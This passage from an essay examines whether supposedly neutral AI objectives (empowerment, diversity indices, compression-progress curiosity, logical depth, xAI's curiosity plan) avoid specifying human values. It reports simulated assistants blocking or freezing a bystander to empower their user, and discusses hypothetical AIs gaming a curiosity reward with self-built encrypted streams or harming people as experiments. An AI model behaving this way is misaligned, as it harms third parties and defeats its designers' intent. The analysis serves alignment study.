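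Habits are an imperfect guide to importance. A programmer can call a variable almost anything, so its name is hard to predict, but the choice rarely matters. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, gave 30 programmers code with mistakes in it and highlighted some of the tokens. Highlighting the tokens to which the code-writing model had assigned the lowest probability was no better than highlighting nothing. In one case it drew attention to a correct function name, while the actual mistake was a 1 that should have been −1. Highlighting the tokens that programmers were most likely to change helped, and people finished faster. The researchers had identified those tokens by recording what nine other programmers changed in the same code. The study was about finding errors rather than sharing out decisions, but both aim to direct a person's attention,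 and the useful signal in the study came from watching people.

The opposite mistake is more worrying. Suppose a programmer is writing a function that closes customers' accounts. Most functions like it also delete the customer's messages, so the assistant writes that line for her. If her company has to keep the messages, this was the most important decision in the function, and she gets to make it only if she notices the line and removes it. A better model would make this happen more often, because it can predict more of what people write and so, with the same threshold, would write more for them.

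The inequality doesn't determine how much an assistant should leave to people, so Ellis and colleagues also had to choose a value for the threshold, η. They used η = 0.32 with the simulated programmers, which required a continuation to be at least about 80% likely. For the user study they used η = 4, which allows continuations that are only about 6% likely, because people in a pilot study tended to prefer it.

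Another approach is to ask about each decision. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) describes a coding agent that identifies design decisions, asks the programmer to make them, and records each answer as a test of the program. Many participants said they would want this when they were unsure what they wanted or when the task was critical. For small edits, or when their goals were clear, they preferred an ordinary agent. Whether a decision is worth leaving to the programmer can therefore vary with the situation, and an agent couldn't tell from next-token probabilities alone.

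### Blocking the corridor

A coding assistant usually deals with one person, but a robot in a home or hospital deals with several. Yang and colleagues built gridworlds with an assistant, the user it is supposed to help, and a bystander. In some, each person earns a reward for touching a key and then reaching a star, and in others just for reaching the star. They can stand on the star together, so both can earn the reward.

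The researchers first trained the two simulated people while the assistant moved at random. They then fixed the people's behaviour and trained the assistant to maximize the user's effective empowerment, without telling it either person's goal. This measure depends on where the user could end up after a few random moves, so the key affects it only as a square she can stand on.

In one grid, the user starts in a corner behind some boxes. The assistant learns to free her by pushing a box to the right, which blocks the corridor the bystander needs. It could have helped her just as much by stepping aside, and it could pull the box back afterwards, but it does neither. The assistant's objective doesn't include the bystander's empowerment, so it gains nothing by clearing the corridor.

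A weaker assistant, which could push boxes but not pull them, helped the user less but harmed the bystander about as much. In another grid, the assistant could also freeze the bystander for four steps at a time. It learned to do this more often as training went on, presumably because a frozen bystander is less likely to get in the user's way.

Nor was the problem peculiar to one formula. The researchers tried three other measures of the user's options:

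- how much her final positions vary
- how many different states she can reach
- how unpredictable her final state is

All three led the assistant to disempower the bystander in the example grids.

Yang and colleagues then made 110 versions of the first grid by moving the key and the star. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the user's empowerment rose during training while the bystander's fell. This happened in 106 versions. In the other four, the star was in the corridor, and the assistant couldn't push the box there.

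These numbers are not a forecast for real homes, because the researchers designed the walls by hand, with a corridor that only one person can pass through at a time, and started the user in a trap. They say that disempowerment doesn't occur in every layout. There is also little evidence from real use. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people lose control in real conversations with language models, doesn't examine how users may harm other people through AI and leaves that question to future research.

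### Information about only one person

More information about the user wouldn't by itself protect the bystander. Even if the assistant knew exactly where the user was going, it would have no reason to consider whether the bystander could get through the corridor unless the user cared about the bystander.

Yang and colleagues say their results challenge the assumption that neutral objectives are inherently safer than objectives based on a person's goals. But the experiments tested only neutral objectives, so they don't show that neutral objectives are more dangerous.

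Designers have to decide whose options or goals count, whichever kind of objective they choose. Myers and colleagues had already called this a key consideration, warning that an assistant could maximize the power of one chosen person or, if the sign of its objective were flipped, minimize the power of someone's political opponents.

### Adding two people's options together

The obvious fix is to make the assistant maximize the sum of the two people's effective empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in the 106 versions of the first grid where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. In about half of them, the bystander's empowerment rose, but only to about 2% above its level with an assistant that acted at random. In the rest, it didn't change significantly. The fix still worked better than the researchers had expected.

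But across the 106 layouts, the user earned significantly less reward than with an assistant that considered only her, while the bystander earned significantly more. In the original layout, at least, both people still did better than with a random assistant. Yang and colleagues also doubt that the method would work well in a crowd, because the assistant would need to know what every bystander can do.

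A plain sum gives each person a weight of 1, but nothing in the measure justifies equal weights. Suppose that pushing the box leaves the user with 3 bits and the bystander with 1, while keeping the corridor clear leaves them with 2 and 2.5. With equal weights, keeping the corridor clear scores higher, 4.5 to 4. If the bystander counts half as much as the user, pushing the box scores higher, 3.5 to 3.25. Heitzig and Potham's formula would give more weight to whoever has less power, and the designers set how much more through ξ.

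The corridor could be in a hospital, with a nurse as the robot's user. If she is taking medicine to a patient and the bystander is a visitor looking for the café, most people would want the robot to push the box. If she is going to lunch and the bystander is a patient trying to reach a toilet, they would want it to keep the corridor clear. The bits can be the same in both cases, so no fixed pair of weights gives the right answer each time.

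## Which differences count as diversity

Diversity is a property of a whole collection, such as the species in a forest or the languages of a country, so an AI that preserved it would not have to decide whose options count. Its designers would still have to decide which differences to treat as diversity, as with the robot that had to clear a bookshelf. Ecologists, economists and philosophers have worked on this problem for larger collections.

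### Variety, balance and disparity

According to Stirling's *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society* (2007), fields as different as ecology and energy policy measure diversity with some combination of three properties. Variety is the number of categories, balance is how evenly things are spread across them, and disparity is how much the categories differ. Raising any one of these while holding the others fixed increases diversity.

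Measuring variety and balance requires categories, which people draw by judging disparity. Twenty species of beetle have more variety than a mix of fifteen insect, reptile and mammal species, but Stirling counts the mix as more diverse. Splitting an electricity system's renewable energy category into wind, solar and hydro increases its variety without any change to its power stations.

Disparity needs distances, and it isn't enough by itself. Suppose one country gets 90% of its electricity from one source and 5% from each of two others, and the three are very different. A second country gets a third of its electricity from each of three sources that are more alike. To compare such cases, Stirling proposes

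*D* = Σ *d*ᵢⱼ × *p*ᵢ × *p*ⱼ

The sum runs over every pair of different categories, *p* is each category's share, and *d* is the distance between the two categories. If the distances are 0.9 in the first country and 0.4 in the second, *D* is 0.08 for the first and 0.13 for the second, so the second is more diverse. If the second country's sources are only 0.2 apart, its *D* falls to 0.07 and the first country is more diverse.

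The distances could reflect the type of fuel, where it comes from, how it travels or what infrastructure it needs. Stirling thinks the search for one definitive index is futile, and offers the formula as a way to see what follows from different people's judgements.

### The ugly duckling

Counting the properties that two things share cannot replace judging how different they are if every possible property counts equally. The physicist Satosi Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, discussed a theorem of his from the 1960s that shows this. He named it after the ugly duckling because it implies that a duckling and a swan are exactly as similar as two swans.

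A simple version treats every possible group of objects as a class, and two objects have a property in common whenever they belong to the same class. The proof takes two lines:

- Among *n* objects, a class that contains both *a* and *b* also contains some selection of the other *n* − 2 objects, and there are 2^(*n*−2) such selections.
- This number is the same whichever pair one starts with, so without weights all pairs are equally alike.

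With two swans and a duckling, *n* is 3, so each pair shares two classes. The swans share the class of the two swans and the class of all three birds. The first swan and the duckling share the class of those two birds and the class of all three. Subtracting the number of classes that contain only one bird of a pair still leaves every pair equally similar, because each bird in a pair belongs to 2^(*n*−2) classes that leave out the other.

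The class "first swan or duckling" looks artificial, but excluding it requires a reason to count some classes more than others. In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, the philosopher Ben Blumson considers several solutions. One is to deny that every possible description picks out a real property. Blumson argues that an influential version of this view fails because it leaves each thing with at most one property, so no two different things resemble each other. He prefers to keep all the properties and weight them by how natural or important they are.

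The choice among these weights matters a great deal to an AI's designers. Naturalness may be a fact about the world. Two chairs share more natural properties than a chair and a cockroach do, and the blog post *Structure and Similarity* (2008) argues that this has nothing to do with our words. An AI could probably learn such facts without learning what anyone values. This resembles Shah's reply to Armstrong's yellow light, and it works about as well here. It rules out "first swan or duckling", but it doesn't settle how much one perfectly natural difference counts relative to another.

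Which differences are important depends on people, as the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in his early-1970s essay *Seven Strictures on Similarity*. He held that a claim of similarity is incomplete until someone says in what respect the things are similar, just as a claim that something is moving is incomplete without a frame of reference. Once the respect is stated, the word "similar" adds nothing. For example, saying that two books are similar in being red means only that both are red.

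Comparing degrees of similarity also requires weighting features, and the weights can change quickly. In Goodman's example of luggage at an airport, a bystander may notice a suitcase's shape and colour, while the pilot cares about its weight and the owner about its destination. Two 20-kilogram suitcases bound for different cities are alike to the pilot but not to their owners. The psychologists Murphy and Medin, quoted in *Respects for Similarity*, reached a similar conclusion in 1985. They held that a feature's weight varies with the context and the task, so there is no unique answer to how similar two objects are.

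Similarity is still a useful concept, because whether two things are similar has a definite answer once we know that the pilot is asking, and why. But an AI told only to preserve diversity lacks that information.

### A formula with a place for similarity

The most widely used measures of biodiversity avoid the problem by treating all species as equally different. By those measures, six species of barnacle are as diverse as six species with almost nothing in common. Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity* (2012), replaced them with a formula that takes three inputs:

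- the share *p*ᵢ of each kind in the collection
- a similarity matrix *Z*, in which *Z*ᵢⱼ runs from 0 if kinds *i* and *j* have nothing in common to 1 if they are identical
- a number *q*, called the order, which sets how little the rare kinds count

From the first two inputs they calculate how ordinary each kind is. This is the average similarity between kind *i* and a randomly chosen member of the collection:

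(*Zp*)ᵢ = Σ *Z*ᵢⱼ × *p*ⱼ

A collection is diverse if its members are, on average, not very ordinary, so

diversity of order *q* = (Σ *p*ᵢ × (*Zp*)ᵢ^(*q*−1))^(1/(1−*q*))

At order 0, rare kinds count almost as much as common ones, and as *q* rises the common kinds dominate. (At order 1 the formula breaks down, and they use the value it approaches.) Order 2 is the easiest to understand:

diversity of order 2 = 1 / Σ *p*ᵢ × *Z*ᵢⱼ × *p*ⱼ

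The sum is the average similarity of two members picked at random. The result is an effective number of kinds, so four equally common kinds with nothing in common score 4.

The matrix largely solves a problem with the measures of reachability and power, whose results changed when somebody divided a category more finely. In an example from Leinster and Cobbold, three species with nothing in common make up 10%, 30% and 60% of a community, which gives a diversity of 2.17 at order 2. Biologists then decide that the most common species is really two equally common ones. Diversity rises to 3.57 if the measure treats these two species as totally different, but only to 2.26 if it gives them a similarity of 0.9.

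The same method could help the robot that had to choose between sixteen shades of paint and an open border. If every pair of shades has a similarity of 0.95, the sixteen shades amount to about 1.05 effective kinds. If every pair of the eight countries has a similarity of 0.3, the countries amount to about 2.58. The robot would then keep the border open, but only because someone had told it that shades of paint are much more alike than countries are.

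### Four languages or four religions

Suppose an AI has to choose between two futures, each with four equally large communities. In future A, each community has its own language, but all four share one religion. In future B, each has its own religion, but all four share one language.

If the measure tracks language, two different communities have a similarity of 0.1 in A and 0.9 in B, where they might differ in accent. Two people picked at random come from the same community a quarter of the time, in which case their similarity is 1. The average similarity in A is therefore 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.325, and its diversity is 1/0.325, or 3.08. In B the average is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.925, and the diversity is 1.08. If the measure tracks religion instead, A has a diversity of 1.08 and B has a diversity of 3.08.

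| What the matrix tracks | Future A | Future B |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3.08 | 1.08 |
| Religion | 1.08 | 3.08 |
| Both, with equal weight | 1.60 | 1.60 |

Weighting the two matrices equally produces a tie. A is more diverse if language gets more than half the weight, and B is more diverse if it gets less. Changing the order *q* makes no difference here, because the communities are all the same size and equally similar to one another.

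An AI could know everything about grammar and theology and still not know how much weight to give differences in each. The two kinds of difference are equally natural, and both are easy to observe. Someone who cared most about moral diversity among people in power might ignore both and compare the futures by that diversity instead.

Leinster and Cobbold expected the complaint that their matrix makes diversity too subjective. They answered that "diversity is subjective", since it depends on which characteristics people consider important, and they regard this flexibility as an advantage. For example, strains of a malaria parasite look almost identical across their whole genomes. A researcher who wants to know how the immune system distinguishes the strains can compare only the genes that matter for that, and will find much more diversity. The matrix therefore depends on the researcher's purpose,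 which is suitable for science but removes the appeal of a neutral objective, since someone has to supply the purpose.

### How conservation biologists have met the problem

The evolutionary tree gives biologists one source of distances between species that doesn't depend on human taste. In 1992 the economist Martin Weitzman proposed a measure of diversity that uses only distances. It adds species to a collection one at a time, and each contributes to the total its distance from the nearest species already there. If the distances come from a regular tree, such as one that records the time since each pair's last common ancestor, the order doesn't affect the total. Otherwise the measure uses the order that gives the largest total.

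Baum and Owe (2024), in *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, give a case that such a measure handles well. Other things being equal, they think it is better to save a rodent and a frog than a rodent and a marsupial, since rodents and marsupials are both mammals. If the rodent and the marsupial are 2 units apart and the frog is 5 units from each of them, the three together score 7. Losing the marsupial lowers the score by 2, while losing the frog lowers it by 5.

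This is about as close as anyone has come to a value-agnostic measure of diversity, but its scope is limited. Stirling points out that a measure based on disparity alone cannot distinguish a species with a healthy population from one with too few members to survive. Most differences between technologies don't form a tree. Even for species, people may care about a plant's place in farming or in a local culture as well as its ancestry. Evolution determines how long ago two species separated, but people still have to decide whether that is what conservation should protect.

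Some biologists and philosophers doubt that biodiversity is a single quantity. In 1971 the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert called diversity a "nonconcept", partly because different indices can rank the same two communities in opposite orders. The philosophers James Maclaurin and Kim Sterelny went further in a 2008 passage that Blumson quotes, calling the project of classifying organisms by overall similarity "hopeless". They argue that if every characteristic counts, a horse fly, a fruit fly and a bee are all equally alike.

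Leinster and Cobbold reply to Hurlbert that the disagreement is informative. They recommend calculating diversity at every order and plotting the results as a curve. A community whose curve is always above another's is more diverse. If the curves cross, the crossing shows whether the communities differ in their rare or common species. A Caribbean coral reef had three fewer species in 2005 than in 1996, but its diversity at order 1 and above had risen by two to three effective species because the coral was spread more evenly among species.

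But curves often cross. Among 16 sites on the Norwegian seabed, the curves cross for at least 53 of the 120 pairs (44%), even though the calculation treated every species as totally different from every other and varied only the order.

The similarity matrix can also reverse a ranking. Researchers in Ecuador counted butterflies of six species in the forest canopy and in the understorey below it. If all species are treated as totally different, diversity at order 2 is 3.68 in the canopy and 3.21 in the understorey. But three of the six species belong to one genus, *Memphis*, and they make up most of the canopy's butterflies. When Leinster and Cobbold gave species of the same genus a similarity of 0.5, which they admit is arbitrary, diversity fell to 2.43 in the canopy and 2.84 in the understorey.

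Any similarity above about 0.2 reverses the order-2 ranking, so a rough estimate of how similar the species are can be enough, as long as the designers have already decided that belonging to the same genus is the kind of similarity that counts.

### Diversity in what language models write

The same choice arises for text. If many people write with the same few language models, their writing may become more alike. *Structure-Aware Diversity Pursuit as an AI Safety Strategy against Homogenization* (Ian Rios-Sialer, 2026) uses "homogenization" to mean a harmful loss of diversity in what models generate, and argues that AI safety researchers should treat it as a primary concern. Training data underrepresent some groups of people, and models often fail to reproduce even the variety in the data. Alignment training can narrow their output further. Making a model choose its words more randomly is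 a poor remedy because it adds incoherence faster than novelty.

Rios-Sialer's alternative starts with a list of features, called structures in the paper, and scores each text from 0 to 1 on how strongly it shows each one. The average scores over everything the model might write describe what is normal for that model, and a text's deviance is the distance of its scores from those averages. Homogenization pushes deviance towards zero, so Rios-Sialer proposes looking for prompts, training methods or other interventions that increase it.

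In the paper's main example, a model completes a sentence about a tough boxer who is also a biker and loves drag. The list records whether the text explicitly mentions a man, a woman or an LGBTQ+ person, and the average scores are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1. An ending in which the boxer loves drag racing with "his gym buddies" scores 1, 0 and 0, which is a straight-line distance of 0.42 from the average. An ending in which the boxer is a woman who learned make-up from drag queens scores 0, 1 and 0, which is a distance of 1.09. If the list recorded mentions of sport, family and money instead, the gym buddies ending might be the more deviant one, even though the model and the sentences would be the same.

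Rios-Sialer accepts this, acknowledging that people disagree about which similarities and differences are meaningful and that the choice of structures is "always opinionated". The method also has separate lists of features for the model to aim at, conserve and avoid, and writing those lists means specifying values. Rios-Sialer leaves open who should write them, but calls for the communities concerned to take part and warns that some minorities prefer not to be visible, so a model that mentioned them more often might not benefit them.

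The proposal also scores fairness, which rewards an even spread across the listed features. Rios-Sialer argues that the weights given to diversity and fairness express an irreducible value judgement. The proof doesn't fully support this claim, because it describes two interventions, each better than the other on one score, without ruling out a third that is at least as good as both on each score. The boxer example has such an intervention, which makes the model mention a man, a woman and an LGBTQ+ person every time. Part of the diversity score rewards any move away from the old averages, so this intervention would get the same scores even if the model always wrote the same sentence, which few people would call diverse. Where no intervention is best on both scores, somebody does have to choose the weights.

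The paper presents a framework but no experiments yet. It is relevant here because its author wants AI developers to pursue diversity but doesn't think they can do so without deciding which differences matter.

### Is diversity good whatever it consists of?

Someone might answer that difference is worth preserving for its own sake, so designers needn't choose among kinds of difference. Baum and Owe argue that many types of diversity have intrinsic value. They imagine that the universe is about to end and only a capsule of three objects will survive. They would rather send a cup, a ball and a shoe than three cups, even though nobody will ever see the objects.

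Perhaps they prefer this only because the objects would be the last relics of human life. To test this, they imagine choosing among blarghs, criftulas and dombits, knowing only that these differ from each other, and find that they would still send one of each.

Anyone who shares this intuition has some reason to think diversity can be good even when we know nothing about its parts. But the story comes with its categories already chosen. Three cups also differ in their scratches and in the position of every atom, and we ignore those differences when we call them three of the same thing. If a criftula were a blargh with a different serial number, the case for sending one of each would look much weaker.

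The definition of diversity matters more for larger collections. Baum and Owe imagine putting the whole human population into a box that maximizes the diversity of its contents. Everyone comes out speaking one common language and one other. Depending on the definition, the box might have given each person a second language unrelated to any other, created a large family of related languages, or varied how many people speak each one.

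They themselves tentatively prefer a mixture. Given room for 100 objects, they would choose 80 to 90 types instead of 100, so that some types had more members than others and the pattern was richer. This preference comes close to valuing complexity for its own sake. It also conflicts with Stirling's definition, under which a more even spread is always more diverse.

The value of diversity is even harder to judge when the things that vary are bad. If the capsule had to carry three people in excruciating pain, would it be better for them to suffer in three different ways or all in the same way? Baum and Owe struggle with this question and tentatively prefer one type of pain. An AI with the same preference would have to know which things are bad before it could tell whether more variety would be an improvement.

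Critics of diversity have used milder examples, such as adding sick people to a mostly healthy population, which increases its diversity. Baum and Owe answer that this is a diversity of amounts, which some definitions don't count, whereas people who value diversity usually mean diversity of types. Their answer holds when people differ only in how healthy they are, but a new disease is a new type. Eradicating smallpox also removed a type, and hardly anyone regrets that on grounds of diversity.

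In a last thought experiment, a genie offers to rearrange the cosmos in the morally best way. One of the two authors would use diversity only to break ties between otherwise equally good arrangements. The other would give it some weight, but not much. So even defenders of diversity would not make it an AI's main goal, and they would still need to describe the other values to the genie.

### Rankings that every reasonable measure supports

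Designers could use several measures of diversity instead of one. Steel, Fazelpour and colleagues (2018) distinguish three concepts of diversity in discussions of science and find that people tend to support them with different arguments about knowledge and ethics. If people want diversity for several reasons, one number is unlikely to serve all of those reasons. *Decomposing diversity into measures of evenness, similarity, and richness* shows how to split Leinster and Cobbold's index into three components, so that a reader can see which has changed.

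Several diversity scores are more informative than one, but an AI that has to act on them needs a rule for when they rank futures differently. A cautious rule is to call one future more diverse than another only if it scores at least as high with every reasonable similarity matrix and higher with at least one.

The rule can settle some comparisons without any weights. In future C, each of the four communities has its own language and its own religion. C scores 3.08 whether the matrix tracks language, religion or any mixture of the two, so it beats both A and B without anyone having to decide whether languages matter more than religions. This takes much less knowledge of human values than a full specification does, because the designers need to list the differences that matter but not say how much each one matters.

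The rule can't rank A against B, because they swap places when the matrix changes. An AI that had to choose between them would need to ask someone or pick on other grounds. Such cases are likely to be common. When only the order varied, 44% of the pairs of Norwegian sites couldn't be ranked, and adding more measures to the test can never make those pairs rankable.

"Reasonable" also needs a definition. If the list includes cooking, and A has four cuisines where C has one, then C no longer beats A. If designers included every possible way of grouping people, almost no rankings would remain. This gives them a reason to keep the list short. But an AI that protected only languages and religions might let everyone's music, food and clothes become the same if this made it slightly easier to keep one more dialect alive.

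Finally, a ranking by diversity doesn't determine how much diversity is worth. Stirling notes that deliberate diversification gives more room to options that people would otherwise rate lower, and he adds a separate weight to his formula for how much performance they are willing to give up. C could be more diverse than B under every reasonable matrix, and its residents might still prefer B, where people share a language and might understand their neighbours more easily.

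## Curiosity and complexity as final goals

Some proposals give a powerful AI a single intellectual aim, such as understanding the universe, and expect people to be safe because they are part of what makes the universe interesting. Such an aim has to do more than an impact penalty, which only restrains an AI that has some other task. The aim is a final goal, meaning the AI pursues it for its own sake, so it has to rank every use the AI could make of the world, including those that leave no room for people.

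### Rewarding compression progress

In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber treats learning as compression. A system that has noticed a regularity in its observations can store them in fewer bits. For example, Newton's law of gravity is a short piece of code that shortens the record of a great many falling apples. Schmidhuber's system earns a reward whenever its compressor improves:

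curiosity reward = *L*(before) − *L*(after)

Here *L* is the number of bits the system needs to store everything it has observed, measured before and after it learns something. Suppose a robot's record takes up 1,000,000 bits. The robot then learns that day follows night, which lets it store the same record in 900,000 bits. It gets 100,000 points for this discovery and none for making it again.

The measure counts data as interesting only if they contain a regularity that the robot hasn't found yet, so unpredictability alone isn't enough. A robot watching a screen of random noise gets no reward, because its predictions never improve. A robot in a dark room soon predicts everything it sees, so it has nothing left to learn and gets no reward either.

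According to Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, Schmidhuber told the 2009 Singularity Summit that progress in compression was the best and most moral goal for an AI, because it would lead the AI to do science and make art. Yudkowsky, who was in the audience, suggested that the AI could earn the reward more easily by building a device that encrypts a long and very regular stream of 1s and 0s with a random secret key. The device would show the AI the encrypted stream, which would look like noise until the device revealed the key.

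Suppose the stream is a million 1s and the key is 256 bits long. Before the AI sees the key, it needs about a million bits to store the stream. Afterwards it needs little more than the key, so it earns almost a million points. The device then picks a new key and starts again. Science has to compete with this as a way of earning points, and unlike new keys, the laws of nature left to discover might one day run out.

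If the designers banned revealed keys because being handed a key isn't a discovery, the AI could still build devices with simple hidden rules and work the rules out for itself. According to Arbital, this pattern is likely in general, since the next-best plan after a forbidden one is often a close variant of it. The designers might instead reward only regularities that the AI had no part in creating. That rule could be written without mentioning human values, but it would exclude the art that Schmidhuber wanted, and probably many experiments. It would also give the AI no reason to keep people around once it had learned what it could from them.

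Arbital suggests that Schmidhuber overlooked the device because people who imagine how an AI might pursue a goal tend to search among plans they would like. Yudkowsky's *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) concludes more broadly that no simple design is enough and that an AI should learn human values in detail. One counterexample is enough to reject this goal, but it can't establish that every simple goal fails.

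### Depth relative to human history

A 2014 post on the forum LessWrong, *Use logical depth relative to human history as objective function for superintelligence*, used a different measure of complexity. Logical depth, which Charles Bennett introduced, is roughly the time a computer needs to produce something from its shortest description. A million 1s are shallow because a tiny program can print them quickly. The results of a million coin tosses are also shallow, because their shortest description is the list itself, which the computer only has to copy. The answers to a long list of hard logic puzzles are deep, because a short program can produce them only after a long computation.

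The post's author saw that an AI could increase depth by chopping people up and turning them into better computers. The formula therefore also refers to *h*, a description of humanity up to now. If *D*(*u*) is the depth of a future universe, and *D*(*u*/*h*) its depth when the computer gets *h* for free, the AI was to maximize *D*(*u*/*h*) / *D*(*u*). After a long discussion, the author replaced this in *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2* with

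*g*(*u*) = *D*(*u*) − *D*(*u*/*h*)

The new formula gives a higher score to a future that builds on the work human history has already done. Suppose two futures both have a depth of 1,000. In one, human history continues, so giving the computer *h* reduces the depth to 400. In the other, the AI has covered the Earth with crystals that power a spreading grey goo, and *h* doesn't reduce the depth at all. The new formula scores them 600 and 0. The old one scores them 0.4 and 1, so an AI maximizing it would have chosen the goo, although the author had designed the formula to preserve humanity.

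The new formula also has a strange maximum. One commenter suggested that the AI would run *h* repeatedly through a scrambling function, like those that make passwords slow to guess. Anyone computing the result without *h* would first have to redo the work of human history, so this future also scores well, even though nobody lives in it. The author wasn't convinced, but a universe that contains only a stored copy of *h* is an even simpler example. If *h* has a depth of 600, that universe scores about 600 − 0, as much as the future in which human history continues.

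Commenters on the first post had worried that an AI might keep people alive in terrible conditions, either as parts of an enormous computer or in pain, because pain made them think frantically and so added depth. The commenter who raised the possibility of pain also doubted that the formula could distinguish a future in which someone stubs a toe from one in which nobody does. The author answered that the aim was to keep humanity in existence, which is a separate problem from creating a utopia. That is a fair response to the doubt about minor harms, but hardly to the worry about torture.

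The author intended *h* in the revised formula to include people's DNA, brain structure and culture, and perhaps the whole record of human history, so that it would contain their values somewhere. One commenter replied that *h* was then "doing almost all of the work", and that designers who had such a description could simply tell the AI not to let what it described cease to exist.

The formula also doesn't make the AI treat the values in *h* as values. The description includes what people want, but the formula gives a person's wishes no more weight than an equally deep fact about their body. A designer could therefore supply an enormous amount of information about people without specifying what they care about.

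Logical depth is a poor substitute for a specification of human values. The essay *Measuring Complexity* points out that logical depth measures how much work it takes to produce something. Useful things often take a lot of work to produce, but when two tools do the same job, the one with the simpler design is usually better.

### As many different states as possible

*Reaction to “Empowerment is (almost) All We Need”*, another forum post, starts from the fear that people will end up building an AI that maximizes something. It argues that the least harmful thing to maximize would be the "diversity of states in the universe", counted over all of time. An AI with this goal would supposedly look after ecosystems, and the people in them, because without them new kinds of things would stop appearing. It would also supposedly be careful, since any action might destroy more states than it created.

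Any proposal about diversity needs a measure of difference. The post uses distances in a "semantic space" in which a cat is closer to a dog than to a chair. An AI could learn such distances from human language, but they would reflect the distinctions people find worth making. If the AI measured physical differences instead, it might prefer a warehouse of oddly shaped crystals to a rainforest.

The argument about ecosystems also makes them valuable only as a means to variety. The AI would have reason to preserve them only until it found a better way to produce variety, and a very capable AI might find one. The post adds human preferences, drawn from research on happiness and morality, as upper layers, but these give way to the more fundamental goal of diversity whenever the two conflict. The preferences would seldom affect the AI's choices, because two options would rarely produce exactly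 the same diversity across the whole universe.

### Musk's plan for xAI

Elon Musk made the best-known proposal of this kind in July 2023, when he described the safety strategy of his new company, xAI. He wanted to make its AI as curious and truth-seeking as possible. He thought an AI that was trying to understand the universe would be on humanity's side because "humanity is just much more interesting than not", just as Earth is far more interesting than Mars. Musk preferred this to programming morality into an AI, since someone would have to decide whose morality to use. He presented his approach as the best he had come up with.

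In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), the blogger Scott Alexander approved of the motive behind the plan but objected to the plan itself. He pointed out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that the flies rarely fare well as a result. A curious AI might find human suffering more interesting than human flourishing, or let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles, then study simulations that need few resources. Even if it wanted to watch people flourish, it would eventually have seen enough. Scientists have built colonies of happy, healthy rats, learned what they could, and returned to less pleasant experiments.

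Schmidhuber holds that a thing is interesting only while the observer is still learning to compress it. An AI whose goal was to seek out interesting things in this sense would lose interest in people as it came to understand them, and a more capable AI would lose interest sooner.

Alexander also objected that nobody knows how to make an AI maximally curious. Training rewards behaviour that looks curious, and many different goals produce that behaviour. An AI that had learned the goal of knowing everything about every atom in the solar system might explore Mayan ruins and the moons of Neptune during training. Once it was powerful enough, it might destroy everything in the solar system, because it could be certain of every fact about an empty solar system.

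*Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful* concludes from difficulties like these that maximal curiosity is about as hard to achieve as alignment with human values. That conclusion concerns how to give an AI any chosen goal, a problem Alexander notes is no worse for Musk than for anyone else. The equivalence claim is about how much designers have to know about human values to choose the goal, so the conclusion isn't evidence for it.

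### More interesting than what?

The objection about fruit flies doesn't depend on training. Musk compared Earth with Mars, and a world with people to one without them, but an AI that maximizes how interesting the world is would compare people with everything else it could make from the same matter and energy. Suppose some measure of interestingness scores Mars at 1, Earth as it is now at 1,000, and an Earth covered in Yudkowsky's encryption devices at 1,000,000. Musk would be right that Earth is vastly more interesting than Mars, but the AI would still replace Earth's people with the devices.

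The same gap appears if the AI wants truth. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that an AI that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because happy, healthy and free people are not a particularly efficient way to produce truths.

A defender of Musk's plan could reply that people are most interesting when nobody interferes with them. A biologist learns things from wild chimpanzees that caged ones don't show, and a free civilization might keep producing ideas that no simulation would predict. This is the best argument for the plan, and a curious AI might keep some people in something like a nature reserve for this reason. But a biologist who doesn't want to disturb the animals also lets them fall ill and kill one another. An AI with the same motive would have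 no reason to cure malaria or stop a war, and would need only enough people to learn from.

Most people would agree that a planet of encryption devices isn't really interesting, but they would be judging it by a human standard. *In Praise of Boredom* observes that people don't mind obeying the same laws of physics every day, yet would hate to play one level of a video game for ever, even if its colours changed slightly each time. A person would likewise find the thousandth encrypted stream repetitive, even though it scores as highly as the first on compression progress.

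Designers could have the AI maximize what people find interesting. This is probably feasible, since a language model can already predict fairly well what would bore a reader. But people are also fascinated by murders, shipwrecks and the fall of empires, and an AI with this goal might cause more of them. For this goal to favor flourishing people over such events, the designers would have to weight each kind of interest by how much people want the thing to happen.

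Those weights would have to be right for every use of the world that a powerful AI might consider, because the AI has no other goal to constrain it. Getting them right comes close to fully specifying human values. The equivalence claim is therefore more plausible for curiosity as a final goal than for an impact penalty, which can help even if it protects only a few things.

### A curious AI with other values

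Most curious people don't perform harmful experiments on other people, because they value other things besides knowledge. Alexander calls understanding the universe an admirable goal for an AI, as long as it isn't the whole alignment strategy.

In his paper, Schmidhuber also gives curiosity a more modest role than he did in his 2009 talk. He writes that the real goal of many systems is to solve problems set by someone else. Curiosity helps when rewards are rare, because a system that understands its surroundings can find solutions faster. He assumes that better explanations can only help, and openly ignores the possibility that curiosity might "kill the cat". In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) treat interestingness as a way to identify tasks or data likely to lead to further progress. One can use curiosity this way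 without assuming that an AI guided only by curiosity would be safe.

Curiosity needs a limit even when it is only one motive among several. Suppose a laboratory robot earns 100 points for finding a drug that works, plus a thousandth of a point for every bit it saves by learning. A discovery that saves 10,000 bits adds 10 points, which usefully encourages exploration. But an encrypted stream of a billion bits would add about a million points, and the robot would abandon the search for a drug. If the designers cap the curiosity reward at 20 points, the stream can no longer outweigh the reward for finding a drug.

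The cap works without a theory of what is truly interesting, but it doesn't protect the patients. The robot might still test a dangerous drug on them without their consent if that is the quickest way to earn the 100 points. The designers have to forbid this with a separate rule, which depends on what people care about. With that rule in place, the robot can follow its curiosity in choosing which molecule to test next, and a poor definition of "interesting" will mostly waste its time.

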